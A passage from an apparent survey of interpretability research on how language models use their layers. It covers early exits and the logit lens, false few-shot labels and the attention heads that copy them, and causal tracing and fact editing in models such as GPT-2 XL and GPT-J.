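Averaging over an answer's tokens can hide the ones that matter. In *One Size Does Not Fit All*, Kaplan (2026) attached trained readouts halfway through frozen models and let a token exit when the readout's confidence passed a threshold. Kaplan set the threshold for each type of text so that 90% of the tokens that exited early were among the full model's likely predictions. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, 96% of tokens in answers to arithmetic problems could then exit halfway, compared with 22% in English explanations of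 everyday topics.

By this measure, arithmetic is the easiest type of text. But when Kaplan graded the answers to 60 new problems, three models that had solved all 60 with every layer solved only 10, 12 and 28 with an early-exit threshold of 0.7. A typical answer had about 200 tokens, perhaps five of which contained the result. Phrases such as "to find the total" make the average depth low even if the digits need the whole network.

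The drop doesn't prove that those five tokens need all the layers. A wrong word early in an answer becomes part of the model's input for later words. Tokens that exit early also leave no activations in the skipped layers for later tokens to attend to, so Kaplan had to approximate them. Still, the result suggests that skipping layers one at a time, as Csordás and colleagues did, may mislead, because a model may work without any one of its late layers but fail without many of them.

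Kaplan's tests also show how much the form of a question can affect early exits. When the prompts asked for explanations of the same topics in Chinese, only 8% of tokens could exit halfway. No native speaker reviewed the translations, but the gap appeared in all three models. A researcher comparing easy and hard questions could therefore mistake a difference in wording for a difference in difficulty.

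### Family stories with more steps

Curth and colleagues controlled difficulty and wording more closely by using short stories in which each sentence states one family relationship. A two-step story might state that Michael has a son, John, and that John has a sister, Elizabeth. The model must complete "Therefore, Elizabeth is Michael's" with "daughter". The stories had 2 to 10 steps, with 100 stories of each length, and every answer was a single token.

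In all the pretrained models, the logit lens gave high probability to family words from about two thirds of the way through the network. In several of the larger models, including Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, accuracy on short stories began to rise several layers before accuracy on long ones. In most of the smaller models, accuracy began to rise at the same layer for all story lengths.

For the intervention, Curth and colleagues changed one relationship in a story, such as "brother" to "father", so that the model's answer changed. They then restored the original vector at one token and one layer and measured how far the model's output moved back toward the original answer. If restoring the changed word's own vector no longer helps after some layer, the information has already spread to other tokens.

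This happened in earlier layers for longer stories. In the main set of up to 30 stories for each setting, the information also tended to reach the last token earlier, but this did not happen in stories with more varied relationships. Curth and colleagues conclude that models use more layers to combine information when there are more steps. If so, models use more layers by starting earlier, and measuring when the answer settles would miss this.

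Longer stories also contain more words, and Slobodkin and colleagues found that the distance between relevant words can change measured depth in BERT. The evidence for pretrained models is therefore limited, as Curth and colleagues say.

Fine-tuning gave clearer results. The researchers trained GPT-2 and Pythia models on 1,000 stories, using either full fine-tuning, which changed all the weights, or LoRA, which trained only small matrices added to the attention modules. After full fine-tuning, the logit lens showed accuracy rising at later layers for longer stories, especially in the larger models. Story length made almost no difference after LoRA.

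Patching in GPT2-large, however, showed that both kinds of fine-tuned model used more layers for longer stories. They began to combine information earlier and finished later. With early exits alone, the researchers would have missed this change in the LoRA models. In the fully fine-tuned models, the greater depth came with a loss of general language ability and worse performance on stories longer than those in training. The LoRA models kept their general language ability and their performance on longer stories.

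### Training a model to use its later layers

In *From Growing to Looping*, Kapl, Angelis and colleagues (2026) applied early exits and interventions to the same models and found that the two methods gave consistent results. They compared a standard 24-layer model of 1.7 billion parameters with models that repeat layers in some form. A "grown" model starts training with few layers and gains more by duplicating those in the middle. A "looped" model runs the same block of layers several times.

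On a task with variables (for example, "a=3, b=8, c=a, d=b, c=?"), the grown and looped models relied more on their later layers than the standard model did by all three measures: the depth score, the overlap between each layer's top five tokens and the final top five, and the accuracy of tuned-lens exits. The standard model's exit accuracy levelled off earlier, while that of the other models kept improving.

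Greater use of later layers did not always lead to better answers. On a set of simple reasoning tasks, the standard model scored 34.6%, the grown model 48.0%, and a model that looped four layers six times 33.8%. The looped model has only four distinct layers, so it may have scored lower because it has fewer parameters. The comparison is between training methods and doesn't show whether any of the models uses more layers for harder questions.

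Kapl and colleagues then repeated a block of four middle layers when running the trained models. This as much as doubled the grown models' accuracy on a word-copying task, although they had never trained with loops. The standard model rarely improved. Some models can therefore use extra layers that they don't normally have.

### Giving an intermediate answer more layers

A model might fail on a hard question because it computes an intermediate answer too late. To answer "What is the capital of the country where Mozart was born?", for example, the model must first find Austria and then its capital. If the layers that look up capitals come before the layer at which "Austria" becomes available, the model can't complete the second step, however many layers remain.

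*Hopping Too Late* (2024) tests this idea with back-patching. The researchers take a token's vector from a later layer, insert it at an earlier layer and run the model on from there, so the vector passes through some layers a second time. If this corrects a wrong answer, the information for the correct answer was already present, but the model needed more processing to use it.

The researchers tried back-patching at the token where the first step takes place and at the last token of the question. In LLaMA 2 13B, vectors from lower layers, where the model resolves the first step, worked best at the first of these tokens, and vectors from upper layers worked best at the last. Back-patching the last token succeeded more often in LLaMA models, which suggests that the second step fails more often than the first. *Hopping Too Late* interprets the improvement as the result of extra time for the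 second step.

This is more direct evidence than finding the intermediate answer at a late layer, because it tests whether the model would do better if that answer arrived earlier. But some corrections may be accidental. LLaMA 2 13B has 40 layers, which gives 780 ways to move a vector from a later layer to an earlier one. A search through many of them could produce a correct answer just by disturbing the model. Running the same search with vectors from unrelated questions would show how often this happens.

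Back-patching also suggests how models could use a fixed range of layers, as Csordás and colleagues claim, even though some questions need more. The model might process every question in the same layers and answer incorrectly when the second step comes too late. Harder questions would then produce more errors without using more layers.

### What a fair comparison would hold fixed

Neither the choice between early exits and interventions nor the choice of model fully explains the disagreement. Hu and colleagues used the logit lens for two of their thresholds and reported no general effect of difficulty, while Curth and colleagues found some effect with both kinds of method. Llama 3.1 8B showed no increase in depth score on harder problems, but answers to shorter family stories appeared earlier in the same model under the logit lens.

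For that model, the difference must come from the task or the measure. Curth and colleagues point to both, because other researchers defined difficulty more loosely and averaged over many answer tokens. The lens also shows the layer at which one answer becomes readable, while the depth score shows which layers affect later tokens. An answer to a harder question could therefore become readable at a later layer without any change in the depth score.

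The number of steps in a question is also an imperfect measure of how many layers it should need, because a model can work out some steps while it reads. Given "a=3, b=a, c=b, c=?", it can store the value 3 at the token for b and then at the token for c, so the final question takes only one lookup. In the order "c=b, b=a, a=3, c=?", no token can hold the value of c until the 3 appears near the end, so more of the steps have to happen in the layers of the last few tokens.

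A decisive experiment could use this difference by varying only the number and order of links while keeping the model, text length, question position and answer the same. Researchers could pad shorter chains with irrelevant assignments to keep the text length equal. They would also need to match the model's accuracy and its confidence in the final answer, because an uncertain answer crosses a fixed threshold later even if the model takes the same steps.

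On these prompts, researchers would read the last token with several lenses, patch in vectors from prompts with a different value, and skip whole groups of layers. If longer chains made the answer readable only at later layers, and patches at the last token also began to change the answer at later layers, the model would be using more layers for harder questions. If only the lens readings shifted, the likelier explanation would be a change in how readable the answer is. If neither the readings nor the patching effects shifted but errors increased, back-patching could show whether the model had run out of layers.

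## False examples in a prompt: from early-exit accuracy to attention heads

Few-shot prompting teaches a language model a task by putting worked examples in the prompt, without changing the model's weights. To have a model sort film reviews, a user might write several reviews, each followed by "positive" or "negative", and then a new review with no label. If the example labels are wrong, the model often gives wrong labels too.

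Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023), in *Overthinking the Truth*, used early exits to find the layers where false examples begin to lower accuracy. They then removed a few components of the model to test what causes the drop.

### Prompts with correct and shifted labels

Halawi and colleagues compared prompts in which every example had the correct label with prompts in which every label was wrong in a consistent way. In a task with three classes, a false prompt might label every animal "plant", every plant "sport" and every sport "animal". Each false prompt could shift the labels differently.

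The study used 14 datasets covering sentiment, hate speech, paraphrases, topics and whether one sentence follows from another. It also introduced a toy dataset of objects to sort into plants, sports and animals. The 11 models had between 410 million and 20 billion parameters, and three had extra training to follow instructions. The study ran 1,000 prompts for each model and dataset, with up to 40 examples per prompt. Because models often favour one label whatever the input, the study adjusted the scoring. In a two-class task, an answer counted as correct if the right label's probability was above its median for the dataset.

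With 40 examples in the prompt, GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters and 28 layers, was 28 percentage points less accurate when the labels were false than when they were correct. The gap was 15 points with random labels and 12 points when half the labels were correct. In tasks with more than two classes, false examples also made GPT-J twice as likely to choose the label they implied, so it was following their pattern and not just getting confused.

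### Where the accuracy curves part

Halawi and colleagues applied the logit lens at every layer. Accuracy tended to rise with depth when the labels in the prompt were correct, but with false labels it followed almost the same curve through the early layers and then fell. They located the split at the layer where the gap between the two curves first reached half its final size. The split came between layers 13 and 14 in GPT-J for all but two datasets, around layer 9 in Pythia-6.9B, and between layers 13 and 17 in Llama-2-7B.

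When the examples in the prompt had false labels, an exit at layer 16 of GPT-J beat the full model on 15 of 16 tasks, and an exit at layer 19 of Llama-2-7B beat its full model on all 16. The tasks include the toy dataset and a variant of a film-review task. As in the image networks, the later layers changed correct answers from an earlier exit into wrong ones.

The advantage is less certain in four of the eleven models, where the chosen exit beat the full model on only 11 of 16 tasks. An exit no better than the full model would do that about one time in ten, even if its layer had been fixed in advance. The chosen layer also varied, from 5 in one model to 36 in another. The wording of the prompt matters too, since accuracy rose and then fell with only 10 of the 15 ways of presenting the film reviews.

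Accuracy can also fall in late layers without any false examples. Halawi and colleagues found that exiting at the layer where the curves for correct and false labels diverge helped on most datasets, even when the labels were correct. Curth and colleagues saw a much larger drop in Phi-4-Reasoning, which reached up to 50% accuracy on ten-step family stories in its middle layers but only 10% at the last layer. They suspect that the prompts lacked the format this model was trained to use. A drop in late layers alone therefore doesn't show that false labels caused it, but a difference between matched curves for correct and false labels is good evidence that the false labels matter.

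### Late heads or late feed-forward blocks

The attention part of each transformer layer has several heads. For each token, a head assigns weights to that token and the ones before it, then adds a weighted mixture of information from them to the token's vector. A head "attends" to the tokens it gives large weights.

Halawi and colleagues guessed that the model represents whether an example's label is correct only from about the layer where the curves diverge. Late attention heads could then attend to the examples and copy their false labels. If so, removing only the late heads should help about as much as removing the entire late layers, and removing only the late feed-forward blocks should help much less. The table shows average accuracy with false labels. "Late" means after layer 16 in GPT-J, 30 in GPT2-XL and 32 in GPT-NeoX.

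| Model | Full model | Late layers removed | Late heads removed | Late feed-forward blocks removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 37.4% | 47.7% | 47.6% | 38.0% |
| GPT2-XL | 42.0% | 44.6% | 46.1% | 42.9% |
| GPT-NeoX | 45.2% | 46.1% | 44.4% | 44.8% |

The GPT-J results fit the prediction closely. The differences for GPT2-XL are in the predicted direction but small compared with standard errors of about 1.5 points. In GPT-NeoX, none of the removals made a clear difference, so there was little effect to attribute to the late heads.

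### Five heads chosen on a toy task

To find the heads responsible, Halawi and colleagues looked for ones that attend to the labels of earlier examples from the same class as the new input. If the new input is "beet", such a head attends to the labels after "tomato", "garlic" and "kale", which a false prompt might give as "sport". They scored each head $h$ by

$$\mathrm{PM}^h=\sum_{i:\,c(x_i)=c(x)}\mathrm{Att}^h(x,y_i)-\frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{i:\,c(x_i)\ne c(x)}\mathrm{Att}^h(x,y_i),$$

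where $x$ is the new input, $x_i$ and $y_i$ are the $i$-th example and its label, $c$ gives the true class, $\mathrm{Att}^h$ is the attention weight and $K$ is the number of classes. Suppose there are three classes with equally many examples. A head that spreads 0.9 of its attention evenly over all the labels scores $0.3-0.6/2=0$. One that puts 0.7 on labels from the right class and 0.2 on the others scores $0.7-0.2/2=0.6$.

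They calculated the scores using only false prompts from the toy dataset. The scores were low in early layers and rose around the layers where the accuracy curves diverge. They then zeroed the outputs of GPT-J's five highest-scoring heads (about 1% of its heads) and tested the model on the other 14 datasets. As a control, they did the same with five random heads.

Removing the chosen heads reduced the accuracy gap between correct and false prompts by an average of 38.9%. Removing the random heads barely raised accuracy with false labels and sometimes widened the gap. When only half the labels were wrong, removing the chosen heads reduced the gap by only about 15%.

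With correct labels, accuracy fell by about 1.3 points on average, though by 6 points on Ethos, a hate-speech dataset. Lower accuracy on correct prompts also narrows the gap between correct and false prompts. But the gap narrowed by about 11 points (38.9% of 28), so most of the reduction must come from better answers to false prompts.

A head can attend to a false label without promoting it, so Halawi and colleagues applied the logit lens to each head's output on the toy task. On average, the five heads raised the false label's logit by 6.5 more than the correct label's. For 100 random sets of five heads, the average difference was −0.04, with a standard deviation of 0.41. The researchers call the five heads "false induction heads", after induction heads, which continue a pattern by copying what followed an earlier occurrence of it.

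### Why this is stronger than one accuracy curve

Comparing correct and false prompts removes many of the problems with inferring depth from early exits. If the logit lens is inaccurate at early layers or biased towards certain words, this should affect both kinds of prompt. Such errors could hide a difference between the accuracy curves, but they are unlikely to create one that appears at nearly the same layer across datasets.

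The search for heads was then a test that the explanation could have failed. The score uses neither a head's layer nor its effect on accuracy, so high-scoring heads could have appeared in any layer, and removing them might not have changed accuracy. Halawi and colleagues also chose the heads on one dataset and tested them on others, so they couldn't have picked heads just because removing them happened to help on the test data.

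The random heads are a fairly weak control, however, because most heads probably pay little attention to the labels. A stricter control would remove late heads that attend strongly to labels of every class, which would show whether matching the class matters. Halawi and colleagues also report the five-head ablation only for GPT-J, the model in which removing late heads had helped most.

### What remains after the ablation

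About 60% of the gap remains. Halawi and colleagues suggest they may have missed some of the components involved. They also note that zero may be far from a head's usual output, so zeroing the output could disrupt the model and lower accuracy. They propose replacing each head's output with its average instead.

In their GPT-J results, an exit at layer 16 scored 64.0% with correct labels and 47.7% with false ones, a gap of about 16 points, compared with 28 for the full model. More than half of the gap was therefore already present at layer 16. Removing every attention head after that layer left a gap of about 17 points. Late heads may explain why accuracy keeps falling, but not the part of the gap that arises before them.

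Other heads may contribute. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) used patching to trace the heads involved when models learn off-by-one addition from examples. It identified two more groups that help process false examples, which it calls previous token heads and consolidation heads.

Removing heads that copy labels may reduce accuracy on correct prompts more in other tasks. Crosbie and Shutova, in *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, removed a small share of the induction heads from Llama-3-8B and InternLM2-20B. Performance on abstract patterns fell by up to about 32%, close to random guessing. On ordinary language tasks, the models lost most of the benefit of examples. The results may differ because Crosbie and Shutova removed different heads from those that Halawi and colleagues found, or because GPT-J could already do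 much of the sentiment and topic classification without examples. In the second case, GPT-J would lose little accuracy on correct prompts without the heads that copy labels, even though those heads are harmful when the labels are false.

### Copying an error or learning new labels

The late change is an error only if the user wanted the labels to have their usual meanings. A prompt that consistently labels good reviews "negative" might instead define a new use of the word, in which case the final answer follows the instructions.

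To test whether the model was simply learning new labels, Halawi and colleagues replaced "positive" and "negative" with "A" and "B". Accuracy with false examples still fell in late layers, but early-exit accuracy was no longer above chance. They conclude that the ordinary meanings of the labels matter.

That result also fits a different explanation. Tao, Chen and Liu (2024) hypothesise that when labels are irrelevant to the task, a model first works out the answer and then translates it into the prompt's labels. With shifted labels, an early exit could output "positive" before the translation to "negative", but if the labels were "A" and "B", no suitable label would be available until the translation was complete. If so, the heads would be carrying out the translation, and ablating them would still have the effect that Halawi and colleagues observed.

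### One false example in newer models

Jiao, Wang and Hu studied a milder kind of corruption in *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning* (2026), using four Qwen3 and Llama 3 models. The models had to infer an arithmetic operation or the meanings of invented words. Without examples, they did no better than chance. One false example among correct ones lowered accuracy by 16 percentage points on average, and by up to 58. In the arithmetic task, when the false example changed Qwen3-4B's answer from correct to wrong, the wrong answer followed the false operation 81% of the time.

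Linear probes detected both the correct and the false operation, most prominently in the early to middle layers. The logit lens gave almost no probability to either until late in the network, where both probabilities rose together. If the same is true of the models that Halawi and colleagues tested, the layer where their accuracy curves diverge is where the false information begins to affect what the output layer can decode, and the information itself is available earlier.

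Jiao and colleagues then found two groups of heads. Those in early to middle layers attended too much to examples in certain positions, and those in late layers shifted support from the correct operation to the false one. Removing a few of these heads improved performance by over 10%. Removing the early group also reduced the late group's support for the false operation, so the late heads depend partly on earlier processing. These results support the role of late heads in newer models, but they don't replicate the loss of a correct early answer, because these models had no correct answer before they read the examples.

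### Early exits as a safeguard

Wynn, Jazbec and colleagues (2026) provide a closer replication in *Controlling the Risk of Corrupted Contexts for Language Models via Early-Exiting*. They used eight classification tasks to test Llama-2-7B, Llama-3-8B and a version of each with extra training to make intermediate layers more readable. Accuracy with false examples again peaked at an intermediate layer and then fell. The curves they show for all eight tasks come from the Llama 3 version with extra training, so these curves are weaker evidence about ordinary models.

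Their prompts also help with the question of relabelling. They replaced the labels with unrelated words, such as "river" for world news, and defined these words in the instructions. The false examples therefore contradicted an explicit definition, so following them was clearly a mistake.

Wynn and colleagues turned the finding into a rule for answering when nobody knows whether the examples are correct:

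1. Run the model with the examples, and stop at the first layer whose confidence in a label reaches a threshold $\lambda$.
2. If no layer reaches it, ignore the examples and use the model's answer to the question alone.

They choose the threshold $\lambda$ using test questions with known answers. For each question, the loss is $1$ if the rule gives a wrong answer where the model without examples was right, $-1$ in the opposite case, and $0$ otherwise. A statistical procedure then selects a $\lambda$ that, with high probability, keeps the average loss below a chosen limit on new questions of the same kind. The measured loss stayed within the limit for all the models and tasks.

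Wynn and colleagues allowed exits only in the second half of the network, because the models were often confident and wrong in the first half. Confidence alone couldn't identify the useful exit, so they needed accuracy curves to set the earliest exit layer. They warn that other applications may need a different cutoff.

The guarantee covers the average over correct and false examples, so gains from the correct ones can offset losses from the false ones. When Wynn and colleagues looked at false examples separately, the loss could exceed the limit. They also tested the rule on T5-Large, an older model, using passages paired with questions that people had written to mislead. The rule ignored the passage for 3.0% of these questions and 0.9% of the answerable ones, so it was somewhat selective but still used the passage for nearly all the misleading questions. In 71% of the misleading cases where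 the rule ignored the passage, the model did better without it.

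## Where a fact is recalled: a test of causal methods

Interventions can mislead researchers too. Factual recall is a good example because several groups have intervened on language models using prompts from the same dataset, CounterFact, and reached different conclusions about which layers matter.

### Tracing one fact through GPT-2 XL

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, introduced causal tracing, a form of activation patching. Their main model was GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers. Given "The Space Needle is in downtown", it continues with "Seattle". Causal tracing runs the model on this prompt in three ways:

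1. In the clean run, the researchers save every token's vector after every layer and record the probability of "Seattle".
2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the input vectors of the subject, "The Space Needle". The probability of "Seattle" falls.
3. In the restoration run, they use the corrupted input again but replace one token's vector at one layer with the saved clean one. The remaining layers then run as usual.

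The indirect effect of token $t$ at layer $\ell$ is the probability that the restoration brings back:

$$\mathrm{IE}(t,\ell)=P_{\text{restored at }(t,\ell)}(\text{Seattle})-P_{\text{corrupted}}(\text{Seattle}).$$

Repeating the third run for every token and layer gives a map of where restoration helps.

Averaged across 1,000 facts the model knew, noise lowered the probability of the right answer from 27.0% to 8.5%. Restoration helped in two places. One was the last token of the prompt in the last layers, which is unsurprising because the output layer computes the answer from there. The other was the last token of the subject in the middle layers, where the average effect peaked at 8.7 percentage points at layer 15 (counting from 0), nearly half of what the noise had removed.

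Meng and colleagues then restored the output of either the feed-forward blocks or attention, but not both. Restoring a single layer's output had almost no effect, so they restored ten layers at a time. At the last subject token, the feed-forward effect peaked at 6.6 points for the window centred on layer 17, which covers layers 13 to 22, about a fifth of the network. The attention effect reached only 1.6 points.

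In a further test, Meng and colleagues restored a clean vector but kept the feed-forward outputs for that token at their corrupted values. Restoring the lowest layers no longer helped, while restoring higher layers still did. This suggests that the feed-forward blocks in between turn the subject's name into facts about it. They proposed that these middle blocks store facts, and any one of them could store a given fact equally well.

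Some facts do not follow the average pattern. For the fact that Mitsubishi Electric is headquartered in Tokyo, the decisive token is "Mitsubishi", and restoring "Electric" has little effect.

### From the subject to the answer

Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, studied the same kind of fact in GPT-2 XL and GPT-J. They examined how information reaches the last token of a prompt such as "Beats Music is owned by", where the model must produce "Apple".

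They first stopped the last token from attending to the subject, in nine neighbouring layers at a time for GPT-2 XL and five for GPT-J. In the middle to upper layers, this cut the probability of the answer by up to 60%. Blocking attention to the other words, which state the relation, cut it by 35% to 45% and had the largest effect in earlier layers. Information about the relation therefore seems to reach the last token before information about the subject.

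Next, they applied the logit lens to the last subject token and measured what share of the top 50 words, excluding common ones, also appeared in Wikipedia passages about the subject. For "Iron Man", the top words at layer 40 of GPT-2 XL included "Marvel", "Avenger" and "Stark". The share rose with depth to nearly 50%. Setting ten early feed-forward blocks to zero reduced the share at layer 40 by about 88%, while doing the same to attention blocks reduced it by less than 30%.

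The final step was extraction. For 68.2% of the prompts, the top word in at least one layer's attention update to the last token was the model's final answer. When the last token couldn't attend to the subject, this fell to 30.2%. Before extraction, the answer ranked only about 1,000th on average in the lens's output for the subject token. Geva and colleagues conclude that attention selects the right attribute rather than just copying the most prominent one. But the answer could also rank low because the lens decodes that layer's format incorrectly.

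Both studies find that feed-forward blocks first add information at the subject token and that attention later carries it to the end of the prompt. But Meng and colleagues point to feed-forward blocks in the middle layers, and Geva and colleagues to those in the early layers. They measured different things, since Meng's experiment restored the probability of a single answer, while Geva's removed blocks and counted related words with a lens. Zeroing ten early blocks also changes the input to every later layer, so it may do damage that has little to do with where the facts are.

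### Editing a fact at other layers

Meng and colleagues tested their proposal by changing weights. Their method, ROME, treats the second weight matrix $W$ of a feed-forward block as a memory that maps a vector for the subject, $k_*$, to a vector for what the model knows about it. To make the model answer "Paris" for the Space Needle, they find a vector $v_*$ that produces "Paris" and set

$$\hat W=W+\frac{(v_*-Wk_*)(C^{-1}k_*)^\top}{(C^{-1}k_*)^\top k_*},$$

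where $C$ summarises the inputs that the matrix receives on ordinary text. The new matrix gives $\hat Wk_*=v_*$ exactly and changes the responses to other inputs as little as possible. The edits worked well, and Meng and colleagues took this as support for the storage of facts in the middle layers.

If so, an edit should work best at the layers where tracing finds the fact. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, checked this fact by fact. They traced 652 facts that GPT-J completes correctly, restoring the feed-forward outputs of five layers at a time. They then used ROME to insert a false answer at each of nine layers, and scored each edit by the share of the possible increase in the false answer's probability:

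$$\frac{p_{\text{after}}-p_{\text{before}}}{1-p_{\text{before}}}.$$

At layer 6, the layer usually edited in GPT-J, facts with larger tracing effects were slightly harder to edit (a correlation of −0.13). At most other layers, tracing effects and edit success were almost unrelated. The next table shows how much of the variance in edit success each predictor explained.

| Predictor | Variance explained |
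|---|---|
| Layer edited | 94.7% |
| Tracing effect at that layer | 1.6% |
| Both | 94.8% |

The table makes tracing look worse than it is. ROME's average score was above 96% at every tested layer except the last, so scores varied little between edits at any one of those layers, and there was little variation for tracing to predict. The failure at the last layer probably accounts for much of the 94.7%.

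Hase and colleagues got a stronger result across four editing methods and five editing tasks, including erasing and reinforcing a fact. The choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variance on average, which left much more to explain, but tracing added at most 3.2 percentage points. It helped most when the task resembled tracing, with noise on the subject and the true answer as the target. Tracing was little help even in choosing where to erase a fact, although erasing seems to depend on location more than overwriting does.

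### Storing, carrying and overriding

Hase and colleagues suggest that causal tracing finds where the model's vectors carry a fact, and that an edit at another layer can override that fact. They don't conclude that causal tracing is wrong.

A small example shows how these roles differ. Suppose the vector holds only two scores, one for "Seattle" and one for "Paris", and both start at 0. For the Space Needle, the feed-forward block in layer 5 adds $(2,0)$ and the other layers add nothing. The weights of layer 5 store the fact. Every vector from layer 5 onwards includes the added scores, so restoring the vector at layer 7 brings back "Seattle" although layer 7 added nothing. If someone then edits layer 9 to add $(0,3)$, the scores become $(2,3)$ and the model answers "Paris", although layer 9 added nothing to the original answer.

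A successful edit therefore shows that a layer can control the answer, but not that the layer normally supplies it. The same limit applies to steering, in which researchers add a vector to a model's activations to change its output.

### When later layers make up for a missing one

Removing a layer can also mislead, because the outputs of later layers may change in response. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) studied this in a 7-billion-parameter model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family, again with CounterFact prompts. It compared two measures of a layer's importance. The direct effect is what the layer's output adds to the logit of the model's top answer. The total effect is how much replacing the layer's output with its output on other prompts, then letting the later layers run, lowers that logit.

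The total effect was smaller for most prompts and layers, although one would expect it to be at least as large, since removing a layer should also harm the layers that rely on it. The two measures correlated weakly except in late layers. In one example, after McGrath and colleagues replaced the output of attention layer 18, attention layer 20 contributed much more to the answer than before, and several later feed-forward blocks that had been lowering the answer's logit lowered it less.

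In an invented example, layer 18 adds 3 to the logit, layer 20 adds 1 and a later feed-forward block subtracts 1, for a total of 3. When a researcher ablates layer 18, layer 20 adds 2.5 and the feed-forward block subtracts 0.5, for a total of 2. The ablation lowers the total by only 1, even though layer 18 contributed 3. With slightly stronger compensation, the ablation would have had no effect, and the researcher might have concluded that the model didn't use layer 18.

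Some training methods switch off parts of a network at random, which could lead it to develop backups, but this model was not trained that way. McGrath and colleagues call their individual examples largely anecdotal. They also note that layer 20 may replace only the lost push towards the answer, or it may also replace the features that layer 18 would have produced. Ablating several layers together could distinguish these possibilities.

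Compensation has the opposite effect on the measure that Csordás and colleagues used, which is how much later layers' updates change. When a later layer compensates, its update changes, so the measure rises even if the answer stays the same.

Layers also counteract one another without any intervention. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared the updates of neighbouring layers in seven model families. In five of them, including Llama 3 and Qwen2, each layer's update tended to point partly against the one before, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2 and values as low as −0.4. The opposition was strongest in the first two thirds of the layers and developed during pretraining. When the researchers changed the strength of one layer's contribution, the next layer adjusted its correction.

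If a layer makes an update that the next layer partly reverses, removing the first layer also leaves the next with nothing to correct, so the answer changes less than the size of the update would suggest. Similarly, an early exit may read something that the next layer removes. GPT-2 didn't show this reversal, so the tracing results for GPT-2 XL may be a poor guide to newer models on this point.

### How the set-up changes the result

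Before restoring anything, researchers must choose how to corrupt the input. Meng and colleagues used noise three times the normal spread of the input vectors. With noise equal to the normal spread, the probability of the correct answer fell so little that the effects of restoration were hard to detect. Using other forms of strong noise, or also corrupting the token after the subject, gave smaller effects but a similar pattern.

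Noise also hides both which landmark the prompt names and that it names a landmark at all. Restoring only the information that the prompt names a landmark could raise the probability of "Seattle" along with that of other cities. If the researchers replaced "Space Needle" with "Eiffel Tower", the corrupted run would still contain a landmark, and only a vector that distinguishes the two would restore the probability of "Seattle".

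The choice of score also matters. Suppose "Seattle" and "Paris" are the only possible answers, and the logit of "Seattle" minus that of "Paris" is 4 in the clean run and −4 in the corrupted run. The table shows three possible restorations.

| Logit difference after restoration | Recovered, by logit difference | Probability of "Seattle" | Recovered, by probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
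| −2 | 25% | 12% | 10% |
| −6 | −25% | 0.2% | −2% |

The second restoration looks less than half as important when measured by probability as it does by logit difference. The third moves the model away from the right answer, but this barely lowers the answer's probability, which was already close to zero.

The choice of intervention can change which part of a layer seems to matter. Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025) repeated causal tracing on 17 models in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*. In most GPT and Llama models, restoring early feed-forward blocks at the last subject token helped most, as in the original study. In Qwen models, and in DeepSeek models built on them, restoring early attention layers also had a large effect.

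They then restored a clean vector while holding either attention or the feed-forward block at its corrupted output, in the layers where the tracing effects were most concentrated. The table shows how much of the restoration effect this removed.

| Model | Attention held corrupted | Feed-forward held corrupted |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 31.3% | 69.5% |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 10.8% | 89.4% |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 8.3% | 83.6% |
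| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | −0.1% | 83.6% |

By this test, attention hardly matters in the two Qwen-based models. In a third test, Choe and colleagues set the attention output to zero in five layers at a time, and the model's top predictions included substantially fewer words related to the subject. They trust this result more because information can bypass a single blocked attention layer. They conclude that Qwen models store many facts in early attention.

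The evidence doesn't fully support that conclusion. Many names consist of several tokens, and information about the earlier tokens can reach the last one only through attention. Blocking early attention may leave the model without the full name, and it would then fail regardless of where the fact is stored. The results also don't divide consistently by model family, since LLaMA-3.2-3B depended on early attention in the third test too, and one DeepSeek model gave inconsistent results.

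### Scoring methods on known variables

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and Wiegreffe, 2025) presents the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, a common test for the many methods of intervening on a model. It covers four tasks and five models, and has two tracks. One scores methods for finding circuits, the components and connections that matter most for a task. The other, which is closer to the question of depth, scores methods for finding a causal variable, an intermediate quantity that the model should compute according to some account of the task, such as the digit to carry in a sum.

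For this track, a method must specify a location in the model and a map that turns the activations there into features. According to *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), a report on a competition that used the benchmark, the method is then scored by changing the relevant feature and checking whether the model's behaviour changes as the variable predicts.

Distributed alignment search did best among the methods that Mueller and colleagues tested. It uses labelled examples to learn which directions to swap between two runs so that the output changes as predicted. Features from sparse autoencoders, which are trained without such labels, did no better than individual neurons. Supervision therefore helps, but distributed alignment search also has an advantage because it is both trained and scored on interventions.

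In the competition, methods that used nonlinear functions during training improved substantially on this track. These methods raise the same problem as powerful probes, because a flexible map may learn to control the answer at a layer where the model doesn't represent the variable, much as the edit to layer 9 produced "Paris". Running the same methods on a model with random weights would help show how much of the score comes from the map.

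### Whether interventions at different depths agree

In *Emergent Causal–Geometric Dynamics Across Depth in Large Language Models*, Haim and McNamee (2026) compared two interventions at every layer of Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 7B. The prompts were simple calendar questions, such as which month is four months after January. One intervention moved the vector of the starting month towards that of another month. The other moved the vector of the last token towards its average on prompts with a different answer.

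Changing the starting month worked in roughly the first two thirds of the layers, and changing the last token worked in roughly the last third. The switch came at nearly the same point in similar tasks with days and hours. Haim and McNamee interpret it as a sharp transition from processing the context to forming the prediction.

Part of this pattern follows from the design. Every prompt ends with the same word, so the last token's vectors are identical at the input and the second intervention has no effect there. It can have an effect only after information about the months has reached the last token. By then, changing the starting month no longer affects the answer. The switch may therefore mark when information moves from one token to another, as in the experiments that blocked attention, without any wider change in what the layers do.

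In a variation on the experiment, Haim and McNamee changed only the direction of each vector and kept its length. This still worked at the last token in late layers, but it largely failed at the starting month, even in the early layers where the original intervention had succeeded. This result is more troubling for causal methods, because a researcher who tried only the second version might have concluded that those layers don't use the month.

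### Errors shared with exit accuracy and errors of their own

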